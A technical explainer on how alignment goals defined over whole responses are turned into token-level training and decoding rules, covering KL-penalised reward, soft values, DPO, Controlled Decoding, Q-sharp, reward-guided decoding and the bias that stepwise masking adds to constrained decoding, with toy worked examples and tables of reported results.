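# Mismatches between token-level and sequence-level objectives in language model alignment

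## Goals set for whole responses, models that choose one token at a time

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. It builds a response to a prompt one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process until it draws an end marker. Developers first train the network to predict a very large body of existing text. They then train it further to make its answers helpful, accurate and safe. Researchers call this further training alignment.

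Alignment goals nearly always concern finished responses. A rater compares two complete answers, or a checker runs a complete program and records whether it passed. Training, however, can only adjust next-token probabilities. Every method therefore has to turn a sequence-level objective, defined on complete responses, into a token-level objective, a sum with one term per token. This conversion is sometimes exact, but it sometimes changes the goal. The changed goal is not necessarily worse, because the exact sequence-level objective can be too noisy to train on.

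### How token probabilities make up a response

Write x for the prompt, y for a response of T tokens y₁ to y_T (the end marker included), and s_t for the prefix at step t: the prompt plus all the response tokens before the t-th. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores on its own attempts, uses the word policy for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. A language model is a policy π whose actions are tokens. By the chain rule of probability,

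π(y | x) = π(y₁ | s₁) × π(y₂ | s₂) × … × π(y_T | s_T)

Any distribution over complete responses can be written exactly as a product of next-token probabilities. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) explain how to recover these probabilities from the distribution in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*. The probability of a token after a prefix is the total probability of all responses that begin with the prefix and that token, divided by the total for all responses that begin with the prefix. The two descriptions therefore correspond one to one. The only technical condition is that generation must stop at some point, which developers ensure with a maximum length.

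For example, a toy model that gives two-word answers might start with "Probably" (probability 0.6) or "Certainly" (0.4). After "Probably", it chooses "yes" or "not" with probability 0.5 each. After "Certainly", it chooses "yes" with probability 0.8 or "not" with probability 0.2. The probability of the full answer "Certainly not" is therefore 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

### Two targets for a whole response

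The simpler target is expected reward. A function r(x, y) scores the complete response, and training looks for the policy with the highest average score over its own responses:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ], with y drawn from π

A policy that chases this number alone tends to drift into strange text that exploits flaws in the scorer. Most alignment work therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model π_ref, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training:

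J_β(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The constant β sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence.

This second target has a known solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) writes as

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

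where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses. A short rearrangement shows why. Substituting the formula into the objective gives J_β(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt) for each prompt. The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π_opt. Maximising penalised reward is therefore the same task as imitating one particular distribution over responses.

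In the toy model, suppose "Certainly not" earns a reward of 1, every other answer earns 0, and β = 0.5. The exponential multiplies the probability of the rewarded answer by e², about 7.39, and Z is 1.51.

| Response | Reference | Reward | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably yes | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Probably not | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Certainly yes | 0.32 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Certainly not | 0.08 | 1 | 0.39 |

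The penalised objective is 0.08 for the reference model and about 0.21 at the optimum. A policy that always answered "Certainly not" would receive the full reward but score about −0.26, because the divergence penalty is larger than the reward. At the optimum, the three unrewarded answers keep the same proportions to one another as in the reference model. An answer that the reference model can never produce still has zero probability, whatever its reward.

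Training is still needed even though the formula is known, because Z(x) sums over every possible response, and there are too many to enumerate at realistic lengths. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) treats fine-tuning as a way to do the computation for inference during training instead of repeating it for every input.

### One action or many

Researchers frame response generation in two ways. In the bandit framing, the prompt is the situation, the complete response is a single action, and the score arrives immediately. In the token-level framing, each prefix is a state and each token is an action. This framing is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of repeated decisions in which every action leads to a new state. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) describes this MDP for language models. In it,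 choosing a token appends it to the prefix, so the next state is not random. Every step before the last earns a reward of zero, and the end marker earns the score of the finished response.

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) shows that the token-level and response-level framings assign the same value to the penalised objective if later rewards are not discounted. The response-level KL divergence equals the expected sum of the token-level divergences, so applying the penalty once to the whole response or token by token gives the same expected total. With a discount factor of 0.99, however, the first token of a 500-token response would receive credit for less than one per cent of the final score. Practitioners generally set the factor to 1.

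Real systems mix the framings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the work behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes its training environment as a bandit but applies the KL penalty at each token. The choice of framing matters more when a model converses or uses tools over several turns. *SeeUPO* (2026) explains that even the version with one action per response then becomes an MDP, because a user or a tool replies between actions and the model does not control the reply.

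### Where the levels agree exactly

Taking the logarithm of the chain rule turns the product into a sum:

log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | s₁) + … + log π(y_T | s_T)

Two of the most widely used training rules inherit their exactness from this line.

One is REINFORCE, the basic algorithm for raising expected reward. The gradient of J, meaning the direction in which to move the network's parameters, is the average of r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) over responses drawn from the current policy. Replace the log-probability of the response by its sum and the gradient becomes the average of

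r(x, y) · [ ∇ log π(y₁ | s₁) + … + ∇ log π(y_T | s_T) ]

The rule for the token-level MDP weights each token's term by all the reward that arrives from that step onwards. Since the whole reward arrives at the end, the weight is r(x, y) for every token, which gives the same expression as the sequence-level rule. The two agree for every sample, not just on average, provided the samples are fresh and the code sums over tokens. Dividing each response's sum by that response's length would give a different objective.

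Raw rewards make this gradient noisy, so practical methods subtract a baseline b, an estimate of the expected score. Subtracting b doesn't change the average gradient as long as b does not depend on the response it corrects, a condition Han and Hu state. The probabilities of all responses sum to one for any parameters, so the average of ∇ log π(y | x) is zero, and multiplying it by a constant still gives zero. The average score of the *other* responses to the same prompt meets the condition. Including the response itself in the average breaks the condition, but with G responses per prompt this only scales the average gradient by (G − 1)/G, which the step size absorbs.

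A response's advantage is its score minus the baseline. A token's advantage is the expected final score after choosing that token minus the expected final score from the prefix before it. If the toy model samples "Certainly not" and the baseline is 0.08, REINFORCE pushes up the log-probability of both words with weight 0.92.

The other exact case is training on demonstrations, where developers show the model good responses and minimise the next-token log loss, the sum of −log π(y_t | s_t) over the tokens of each demonstration. By the same identity, this sum equals −log π(y | x), the negative log-likelihood of the whole response. For "Certainly not", the token losses are 0.92 and 1.61, which add up to 2.53, or −log 0.08. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) derives the general result that minimising next-token log loss is exactly maximum likelihood estimation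 for whole sequences. Fitting the joint distribution is the same as fitting all the next-token distributions at once, each weighted by how often its prefix occurs in the data.

### Is next-token training myopic?

The next-token losses for a response add up to its negative log-likelihood, and the correct probability of a token already counts every continuation that could follow it. In the toy model, "Certainly" has probability 0.4 because the responses that begin with it have probabilities 0.32 and 0.08. Many accounts nevertheless describe next-token prediction as short-sighted, which is wrong as a claim about the objective. For example, Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, say its core limitation is a "greedy, myopic nature" because the loss treats each token independently and uses only the immediate context.

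Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, without considering what can follow it. In the toy example, it starts with "Probably" and so cannot produce "Certainly yes", the most probable of the four responses. But greedy decoding is a rule for generating text, and the training loss does not require it. The survey's description of log loss as an indirect proxy for helpfulness or truth is better supported. Maximum likelihood training reproduces the demonstrations, including their faults, and its objective contains no term for reward. This mismatch is in the goal itself, so a sequence-level likelihood has it too.

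Blondel and colleagues prove that, if a model can represent any function, minimising the next-token loss gives the same distribution as training a model that scores complete responses and normalises once over all of them. They also trained both kinds of model on synthetic data with a vocabulary and length small enough to compute the normaliser exactly. Both reached the same minimum loss, and their loss curves stayed very close throughout training. On this account, next-token models fail at planning because the minimum is hard to reach, not because of the objective.

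That difficulty can be severe, because a left-to-right model has to account for everything about the future in a score it computes from the past. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives the example of a text that states a large number and then lists its prime factors. A program that can work in any order picks the primes first, multiplies them and writes out the sentence. A model that receives the number as a prompt must factor it, which no efficient model is likely to manage, since researchers generally assume that factoring products of two large random primes is intractable. The equivalence of the two levels holds for probabilities but doesn't guarantee that a model can compute them in a reasonable time.

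Their main theorem is more encouraging. It concerns tests of bounded size that use a prefix and the next k tokens to distinguish the model's text from the training data. If such a test succeeds, it can be used to reweight the model's output and lower the next-token loss. So when a slightly larger network would barely lower the loss, no such test can succeed by much. The network size the theorem requires is polynomial in k and does not depend on the length of the document. However, the theorem covers recurrent networks, an older design than transformers, and assumes that training succeeds in minimising the loss. Its bound on computing time also grows faster than exponentially in k. I would not rely on it for long windows, but it does show that training on a one-token loss can teach a model structure that spans several tokens.

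*How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls next-token accuracy a "nominally myopic objective" but argues that training still rewards thinking ahead, because anticipating where a text is going helps predict its next word. In a transformer, later positions use the internal computations of earlier ones, so the loss on a later token also shapes how the model processes earlier tokens.

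### Four training methods

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has three stages. Developers fine-tune a model on demonstrations, fit a reward model to human comparisons between responses, and then train the first model further to score well under the reward model while staying close to its fine-tuned version.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the classic algorithm for the last stage. Alongside the policy, it trains a value function that estimates the expected final score from each prefix, which is used to compute an advantage for each token. PPO then updates the policy in several small steps on the same samples. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction, typically 10 or 20 per cent, of its value when the samples were drawn.

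DeepSeek's Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the value function. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in a response receives the result as its advantage. GRPO has elements of both the token and sequence levels, and papers classify it differently. Brown and colleagues place it in the completion-level setting, while *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) counts it among methods with token-level objectives.

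Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Rearranging the formula for π_opt to solve for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x). The Z(x) term cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this to train the policy on preference pairs with a simple classification loss.

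### Where gaps enter

Lookahead is the most basic difficulty. In the toy example, the optimum raises the probability of "Certainly" from 0.40 to 0.60 because one of its continuations is rewarded, although the word itself is not. The right increase depends on the soft value of the prefix, which is the log of the average exponentiated reward over all the ways the reference model could finish the response. According to Blondel and colleagues, converting response scores to next-token scores exactly takes computation on the order of the vocabulary size raised to the power of the response length. Practical methods estimate the soft value or leave it out.

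Normalisation causes a related error. The optimum divides by Z(x) once, after weighing all responses. If a program instead applies the reward only at the second word and rescales the probabilities there to sum to one, "Certainly" stays at 0.40, and "Certainly not" gets 0.26 instead of the optimal 0.39.

A gradient can be missing terms even when the objective is exact. The KL penalty is a sum over tokens, averaged over prefixes that the policy generates, so changing an early token changes the later prefixes and their penalties. Code that differentiates each token's penalty while treating the prefixes as fixed leaves this effect out of the gradient.

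A single score at the end of a response of several thousand tokens does not show which steps deserve credit. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) attributes unstable training to using this one global signal to update every token, with little distinction between them. REINFORCE's gradient estimates are still correct on average, but they can be very noisy.

The REINFORCE identity requires samples from the current policy, which large training runs rarely have. Zheng and colleagues attribute this partly to engineers splitting a big batch of responses into several updates, so the policy has changed by the later ones. The software that generates text also computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. Importance ratios, which divide the current probability by the probability at sampling time, correct for these differences. A single ratio for the whole response keeps the original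 objective but can vary enormously, because it multiplies the discrepancies of all the tokens. Separate ratios for each token are much steadier, but training with them optimises a surrogate that matches the original objective only while the current and sampling policies stay close.

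## Looking ahead: the exact next-token rule and its approximations

The penalised optimum π_opt assigns probabilities to finished responses, but a program that generates from it one token at a time needs next-token probabilities. Each of these is a ratio of two totals over complete responses. In the division Z(x) cancels, and so does the reference probability of the prefix. What remains is an average over possible endings. The soft value of a prefix s is this average on a log scale:

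V(s) = β log E_ref[ exp( r(x, y) / β ) | s ]

The expectation runs over the endings that the reference model would write after s. Writing s + a for the prefix with token a appended, the exact rule is

π_opt(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp( ( V(s + a) − V(s) ) / β )

The rule makes a token more likely if it raises the soft value and less likely if it lowers it. The resulting probabilities already sum to one, because exp(V(s)/β) is the reference model's average of exp(V(s + a)/β) over next tokens. The soft value of a finished response is its reward, and the soft value of the prompt alone is β log Z(x). Multiplying the rule over all the tokens of a response cancels the intermediate values and recovers the whole-response formula.

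When β is large compared with the spread of the rewards, the soft value is close to the mean reward plus the variance divided by 2β. As β shrinks, the soft value approaches the highest reward that the reference model could still reach. A prefix whose possible endings differ in reward therefore has a soft value above its mean reward, because the choice of later tokens can favour the better endings.

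### A two-step example

Suppose a model writes exactly two tokens, each either A or B. The reference model gives each of the four possible responses a probability of 0.25, and β = 1.

| Response | exp(reward) | Reward | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 5 | 1.61 | 0.36 |
| AB | 1 | 0 | 0.07 |
| BA | 4 | 1.39 | 0.29 |
| BB | 4 | 1.39 | 0.29 |

AA is the best response and the most probable one at the optimum, but the probability of starting with A is only 6/14, or 0.43. The average of exp(reward) is 3 after A, 4 after B and 3.5 before the first token, so the rule gives A a probability of 0.5 × 3/3.5. A response that starts with A may end up as AB, which has a far lower reward than any response that starts with B. At the optimum, the token after A is another A with probability 5/6, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

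If we replace the soft value with the mean reward, which is 0.80 after A and 1.39 after B, and rescale the probabilities to sum to one, A's probability is 0.36 instead of 0.43. At β = 1, this mistake lowers the penalised objective only slightly, from 1.25 to 1.24. The two rules differ more when the penalty is weaker.

| β | Probability of starting with A, soft value | Same, mean reward |
|---|---|---|
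| 1 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.003 |

As β falls, the optimum moves towards AA, while the mean-reward rule moves towards B, where the mean is higher.

### The cost of the exact rule

The rule exists for any reward, but it is hard to compute. The soft value averages over every possible ending, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 endings of just twenty tokens.

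Blondel and colleagues show that the cost lies in one direction only. Matching a model that normalises once over all responses, known as an energy-based model, requires a next-token score q equal to the immediate reward plus the soft value of the next prefix:

q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s + a)

The reward here includes the log-probability under the reference model. Recovering r from a given language model takes little computation. The work is proportional to the vocabulary size times the response length, and a program can handle all positions in parallel. Computing q from r requires starting at the ends of all possible responses and working backwards.

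Training avoids this explicit computation because a network can learn q from samples. Blondel and colleagues show that a transformer can approximate the exact q as closely as desired, although its internal vectors have to grow with the vocabulary. It remains an open question how much harder q is to learn than a score for complete responses.

### A language model as a Q-function

Reinforcement learning has its own name for a score like q. A Q-function gives the total future reward of taking an action in a state and acting optimally from then on. A soft Q-function also counts the KL penalties. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that every language model is the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. In the token-level MDP, the optimal policy satisfies

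π(a | s) = exp( ( Q(s, a) − V(s) ) / β ), with V(s) = β log Σ_a exp( Q(s, a) / β )

This is the softmax function, which language models already use to turn their raw scores, called logits, into probabilities. The logits can therefore stand in for Q. To find the reward that makes them optimal, Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the Bellman equation, which links the value of one step to the value of the next:

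r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − β log π_ref(a | s) − V(s + a)

The last term is zero at the end marker. Under mild assumptions, they prove that each reward function corresponds to exactly one Q-function.

The result does not show that a model is good, because a model that writes nonsense is also optimal for a reward that favors nonsense. The model's probabilities also do not determine a unique reward. Adding a constant to all the logits after one prefix leaves the softmax unchanged, but it raises the implied reward of every token that could follow the prefix and lowers the implied reward of the token that completed the prefix by the same amount. The probabilities determine only the differences in total reward between responses to the same prompt.

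The Q-function view gives individual token probabilities a meaning. Taking logs in the exact rule shows that β times a token's log-ratio, log( π_opt(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ), is the change in soft value that the token causes. In the two-step example, the opening A of AA scores −0.15 and the closing A scores +0.51. They add up to 0.36, which is the reward of 1.61 minus the prompt's soft value of 1.25. So a token can score below zero and still begin the best response. DPO trains log-ratios of this kind. The same distinction applies to *REAR* (2026), which ranks candidate responses by comparing their probabilities with and without a written preference in the prompt. Its log-ratio is an exact reward for a complete response, because the value terms cancel, but those terms remain at a single token.

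### Controlled Decoding: steering by the mean reward

A developer can leave the language model frozen and adjust its next-token probabilities during generation, instead of training it to follow the exact rule. A small value model can steer a much larger language model this way, and the developer can change the strength of the steering without retraining either model.

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train such a value model to predict the mean reward that the reference model would earn from a prefix onwards:

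V_mean(s) = E_ref[ r(x, y) | s ]

At each prefix, their decoding policy maximises

λ · E[ V_mean(s + a) − V_mean(s) ] − KL( π(· | s) ‖ π_ref(· | s) ), with a drawn from π

where λ plays the role of 1/β and the KL term covers only the next token. The solution is

π(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) · exp( λ · V_mean(s + a) )

This has the same form as the exact rule, with the mean reward in place of the soft value. The two rules differ because V_mean is calculated as if the reference model writes the rest without steering, but Controlled Decoding keeps steering at every later token. In the two-step example, the reference model follows an A with A or B equally often, which gives the mean of 0.80, while the steered policy would write another A five times out of six.

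Maximising this objective at each step can't make the policy worse than the reference model on the penalised objective, because keeping the reference probabilities is always an option and scores zero. This is one round of policy improvement, in reinforcement learning terms, and reaching the optimum generally takes more than one. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their formulation is "more restrictive" than the sequence-level one, but they still evaluate it by mean reward against whole-response KL divergence, a comparison that favours PPO and DPO.

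"Controlled Decoding from Language Models" trains the value model in two ways. The simpler one, taken from an earlier method called FUDGE, samples responses from the reference model, labels every prefix with the final reward of its response, and fits the value model to these labels by squared error. The alternative, CD-Q, fits the value of each prefix to the average value one token later, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. CD-Q can learn from responses that another model wrote.

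A blockwise version samples K continuations of M tokens each, keeps the one with the highest value and repeats. It needs up to ten times fewer samples to reach the same reward as picking the best of several complete responses, and it can show the user text after M tokens instead of waiting for those responses to finish. Mudgal and colleagues point out that it doesn't optimise the whole-response objective either.

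PPO already trains a value function, which practitioners usually discard afterwards. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) uses it to guide a tree search, which explores several continuations before choosing a token.

### Learning the soft value instead

*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which steering by the mean reward performs badly. A model chooses between two branches. The left branch always gives a reward of 0.1. The right branch gives a reward of 1 if the model takes a step to which the reference model assigns probability 0.05, and 0 otherwise. Under the reference model, the mean rewards are 0.1 for the left branch and 0.05 for the right, so as β approaches zero, Controlled Decoding always chooses the left branch and gets 0.1. The exact rule chooses the right branch, takes the rare step and gets 1. If the reference model seldom chooses the left branch,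 Controlled Decoding also has a higher KL divergence from the reference model than the exact rule does.

The soft value can be learned from reference-model samples alone, even though it describes the future under the optimal policy, which nobody has. This works because appending a token to a prefix has only one possible result, and in such an environment the recursive definition of the optimal value reduces to the average over reference samples given at the start of this section. The practical obstacle is that exp(r/β) can vary enormously. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, it ranges from 1 to about 22,000, so a few high-reward samples can dominate the average.

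Zhou and colleagues' algorithm, Q♯, avoids averaging these numbers directly. It learns the distribution of the final reward after each prefix, then computes the soft value from it for any β. When an answer is either right or wrong, the distribution reduces to the probability that the reference model would finish correctly. To collect training data, the steered policy writes the opening of a response and the reference model finishes it. The value model therefore trains on the kinds of prefixes it will be used on, while still estimating the same quantity.

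They tested Q♯ on mathematics problems with value models of one billion parameters steering versions of Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy: reference | Controlled Decoding | Q♯ | KL: Controlled Decoding | Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
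| Llama 3, MATH (competition problems) | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

The gains in accuracy over Controlled Decoding are small, between 0.6 and 2.2 points, but the difference in KL divergence is large, which the two formulas may explain. Suppose the reward is right-or-wrong, β = 0.1, and one token leads to a correct answer 60 per cent of the time and another 90 per cent. The exact rule multiplies the odds of the better token by 1.5, while the mean-reward rule multiplies them by 20 and so takes the policy much further from the reference model for the same improvement.

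Some of the accuracy gap may not come from soft values. In Zhou and colleagues' ablations, training Q♯ with squared error lowered its accuracy by 0.9 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MATH, and a second round of data collection raised it by about one point on each. Controlled Decoding as originally published uses squared error and a fixed dataset.

A different test suggests that having some estimate of the future matters more than having the right one. In the star-graph task, several paths lead out from a central node, and the model must write the path to a given goal. Models trained on next-token prediction learn to pick a first step at random and follow that path to the end, so with five paths they are right a fifth of the time. Q♯ and Controlled Decoding both brought accuracy close to 100 per cent. REINFORCE did no better than guessing, and DPO's accuracy fell to zero because it pushed down the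 probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected paths. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is difficult to unlearn once it is in the model's weights, and a separate value model does not have to unlearn it.

### Refining the values in rounds

*Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is also motivated by the concern that a value model trained on the reference model's responses may be inaccurate on the prefixes that steering leads to. Its method, Iterative Value Refinement, samples four responses per prompt and trains a value model on them. It then uses the value model to steer the next round of sampling and trains again on the better responses.

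Unlike Q♯, the method lets the steered policy finish the responses as well as start them, which changes what the value model estimates. Liu and colleagues define their target as the mean reward under the optimal policy and describe it as inaccessible. This target is wrong for the penalised objective because it leaves out the KL penalties that the policy will incur later. In the two-step example, the first round uses the mean reward under the reference model, which gives A a probability of 0.36. After one refinement, the value of A is 5/6 × 1.61 = 1.34, and its probability rises to 0.49, past the exact probability of 0.43.

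Refinement accounts for only part of the measured gains. Liu and colleagues tested the method with beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and extends the ones with the highest values.

| Value model | Reward, summaries | Reward, dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | 4.05 | about 2.7 |
| Four responses per prompt, no refinement | 4.25 | 2.8 |
| With refinement | 4.3 | 3.1 |

On summaries, most of the improvement came from the extra samples. On dialogue, refinement contributed more, and a third round added little. The beam search applies no KL penalty, so the error in the target matters less than it would in penalised sampling. GPT-4 preferred the refined method to the unsteered model in 77.5 per cent of dialogues, compared with 72.5 for DPO and 64.9 for FUDGE. Liu and colleagues estimate that training took half as much computation as DPO but eight times as much as FUDGE.

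The values also transferred between models. A value model trained on responses from a three-billion-parameter Llama model raised the reward of responses from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model from 7.67 to 20.42. On 200 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, steering an uncensored Llama 3 raised its share of safe responses from 65 to 86 per cent. The method chooses only among continuations that are likely under the reference model, so it cannot produce good responses outside that set.

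### Scoring unfinished responses with a reward model

Training a value model requires many sampled responses. A cheaper approach takes an ordinary reward model and applies it to the unfinished text. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the general form of these methods, in which each candidate token receives the score

log π_ref(a | s) + w · r(s + a)

and a softmax over the scores gives the new probabilities. The weight w again corresponds to 1/β. ARGS, a method from 2024, uses a reward model trained only on finished responses for r.

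Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a reward model trained with the standard loss can assign any score to an unfinished response, because that loss compares only complete responses. A model could fit the data perfectly while returning zero for every prefix and the correct reward at the end. Steering would then have no effect until the last token. The theorem shows only that training does not guarantee useful prefix scores. Real networks usually generalise better than this worst case, and ARGS did beat unsteered sampling in Rashid and colleagues' tests.

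Their remedy, PARGS, trains the reward model on prefixes directly. It cuts the preferred and the rejected response at the same length i and applies the usual comparison loss to the two fragments:

L_i = −E[ log σ( r(preferred prefix) − r(rejected prefix) ) ]

where σ is the logistic function. The label comes from the complete pair, because people find it hard to compare fragments. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the gap between the scores of two prefixes equals the log-odds that a response continuing one of them beats a response continuing the other. The scores of unfinished text now have a definite meaning.

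They still do not define a single whole-response policy. For each length i, using the prefix scores as rewards gives a penalised optimum over texts of that length. Rashid and colleagues prove that the next-token probability in PARGS is proportional to the optimum for length i divided by the optimum for length i − 1, and that these two optima are in general different policies. In an exact decomposition, summing out the last token from the policy for length i would give the policy for length i − 1. This fails in the two-step example if the mean reward serves as the score of a one-token text. The optimum over one-token texts then starts with A 36 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for the optimum over complete responses.

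The policies for all lengths are consistent with one another whenever exp(w · score) for each prefix equals the reference model's average of the same quantity one token later. Soft values meet this condition by definition, so Rashid and colleagues go too far in calling the mismatch inherent to RLHF. Computing soft values exactly is intractable, and Rashid and colleagues accept the mismatch in exchange for a procedure whose running time grows only linearly with length.

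The methods were compared on three tasks, with 100 prompts per task. A separate reward model, trained on complete responses, scored the outputs. Rewards can be compared only within a column.

| Method | Summaries (GPT2-large) | Dialogue (Llama-2-7b) | Instructions (Zephyr-7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
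| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |
| Best of ten complete responses | 2.2 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

PARGS had the highest reward of the steering methods on every task, although its lead over ARGS on dialogue was only half the standard error. On summaries it nearly matched PPO, which scored 2.41. GPT-4 preferred PARGS's summary to ARGS's in 73 per cent of comparisons, but preferred PARGS's response to DPO's in only 27 per cent of the dialogues, with 14 per cent ties.

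Choosing the best of ten complete responses, the simplest sequence-level method, was the strongest competitor. It won by a wide margin on dialogue and instructions because its reward model was trained on complete responses and scores only complete responses. It requires nine extra generations. PARGS scores ten candidate tokens at every step, which adds about half the language model's own computation with Llama-2-7b but more than four times as much with GPT2-large, because the reward model is then about the same size as the language model.

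Controlled Decoding's poor results on summaries are hard to reconcile with those of Liu and colleagues. In their tests, FUDGE, the same kind of value model that Rashid and colleagues used for Controlled Decoding, scored 4.05 on summaries, while ARGS scored only 3.55. The two studies used different models and decoding procedures, and how well a value model is fitted seems to matter at least as much as which quantity it is fitted to.

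### When the learned values are wrong

Fitting a value model can fail completely. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes a test of Controlled Decoding with a value model trained on 10,000 prompts, each with ten responses from Llama 3 8B Instruct. The value model gave no meaningful estimate of the reward of Llama's completions, although the same architecture had worked with responses from Qwen-3-8B. The researchers also tried a range of learning rates and other architectures, and they suspect that the decoding method itself is the problem.

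In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) study milder errors. They first show how exact soft values can reduce the number of sampling attempts. Without these values, a program can sample complete responses from the reference model and accept each with probability proportional to exp(r/β). This produces the right distribution, but for some targets it takes more than 2^T attempts for a response of T tokens. With exact soft values, the program can accept or reject one token at a time, and about two attempts per token are enough for the same targets.

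A value estimate can be close to the true value at every prefix and still be useless for choosing tokens. In one example, each token is 0 or 1 and the reward is the share of 1s. At the chosen β, the optimal policy writes a 1 with probability 0.73 at every step. Suppose the value estimate lags by one token, so each prefix receives the correct value of the prefix before it. On the exponential scale, the estimate is never off by more than a factor of two. But it is identical for both candidate tokens, so steering has no effect and the model writes 0s and 1s equally often.

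A lagging estimate is still useful if the program can delete the token it just wrote, because the estimate contains some information about that token. Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, moves at random through the tree of possible prefixes. Let V̂ be the estimate of exp(V/β). From prefix s, VGB appends token a with probability proportional to π_ref(a | s) · V̂(s + a) and deletes the latest token with probability proportional to V̂(s). After a bad token, the estimates for longer prefixes drop, so deletion becomes more likely. If the program scores finished responses with the true reward and the estimates for prefixes stay within a fixed factor of the truth, the distribution of finished responses can be brought as close to π_opt as desired.

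VGB is slower because the number of moves it makes grows at least with the square of the response length. Rohatgi and colleagues compared it with ordinary token-by-token steering by using Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small open model, to generate test cases for a Python function. VGB clearly improved only the mix of test-case lengths, reducing its error from 92 to 70. The mix of data types and the share of distinct test cases hardly changed.

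## Renormalising at every step: constraints, truncation and temperature

Software that reads a language model's output often needs it in a fixed format, such as a JSON object or a database query. Most systems enforce the format with a mask. Before sampling each token, they set the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. This is called local normalisation because the rescaling happens separately at every step.

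The user normally wants the model's own distribution over complete responses, restricted to the valid ones. That requires global normalisation, which removes the invalid responses and rescales the rest once. Renormalising at every step allows the same responses but gives them different probabilities.

### Three binary digits

*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a model that writes three binary digits, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. The string must contain exactly one 1. Three strings qualify, and the model assigns them equal probability, so each should have probability 1/3 under the constraint.

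The mask has no effect on the first digit, because a valid string can start with either 0 or 1. If the first digit is 1, the mask forces the other two to be 0, so 100 receives half the probability. The strings 001 and 010 share the other half.

| String | Original probability | Share kept at each step | Stepwise masking | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1/8 | 1, 1, 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 010 | 1/8 | 1, 1, 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
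| 100 | 1/8 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Stepwise masking divides a string's original probability by the product of the shares of probability that the mask keeps at each step, whereas global normalisation divides every string's probability by the same number, here 3/8. Masking therefore favours responses that pass through points where the mask removes a lot of probability. The exact rule would weight each first digit by the model's chance of finishing validly after it, which is 1/2 after a 0 and 1/4 after a 1, so a 0 would come first two-thirds of the time. For a general reward, the soft value supplies the lookahead that this chance provides here.

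The error can be much larger. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example using strings of five binary digits, where one that starts with 0 may continue only with 0s. Of the 17 valid strings, 16 start with 1. Stepwise masking produces 00000 half the time, but the correct probability is 1/17. The error grows with string length because the correct probability shrinks while the masked one stays at 1/2.

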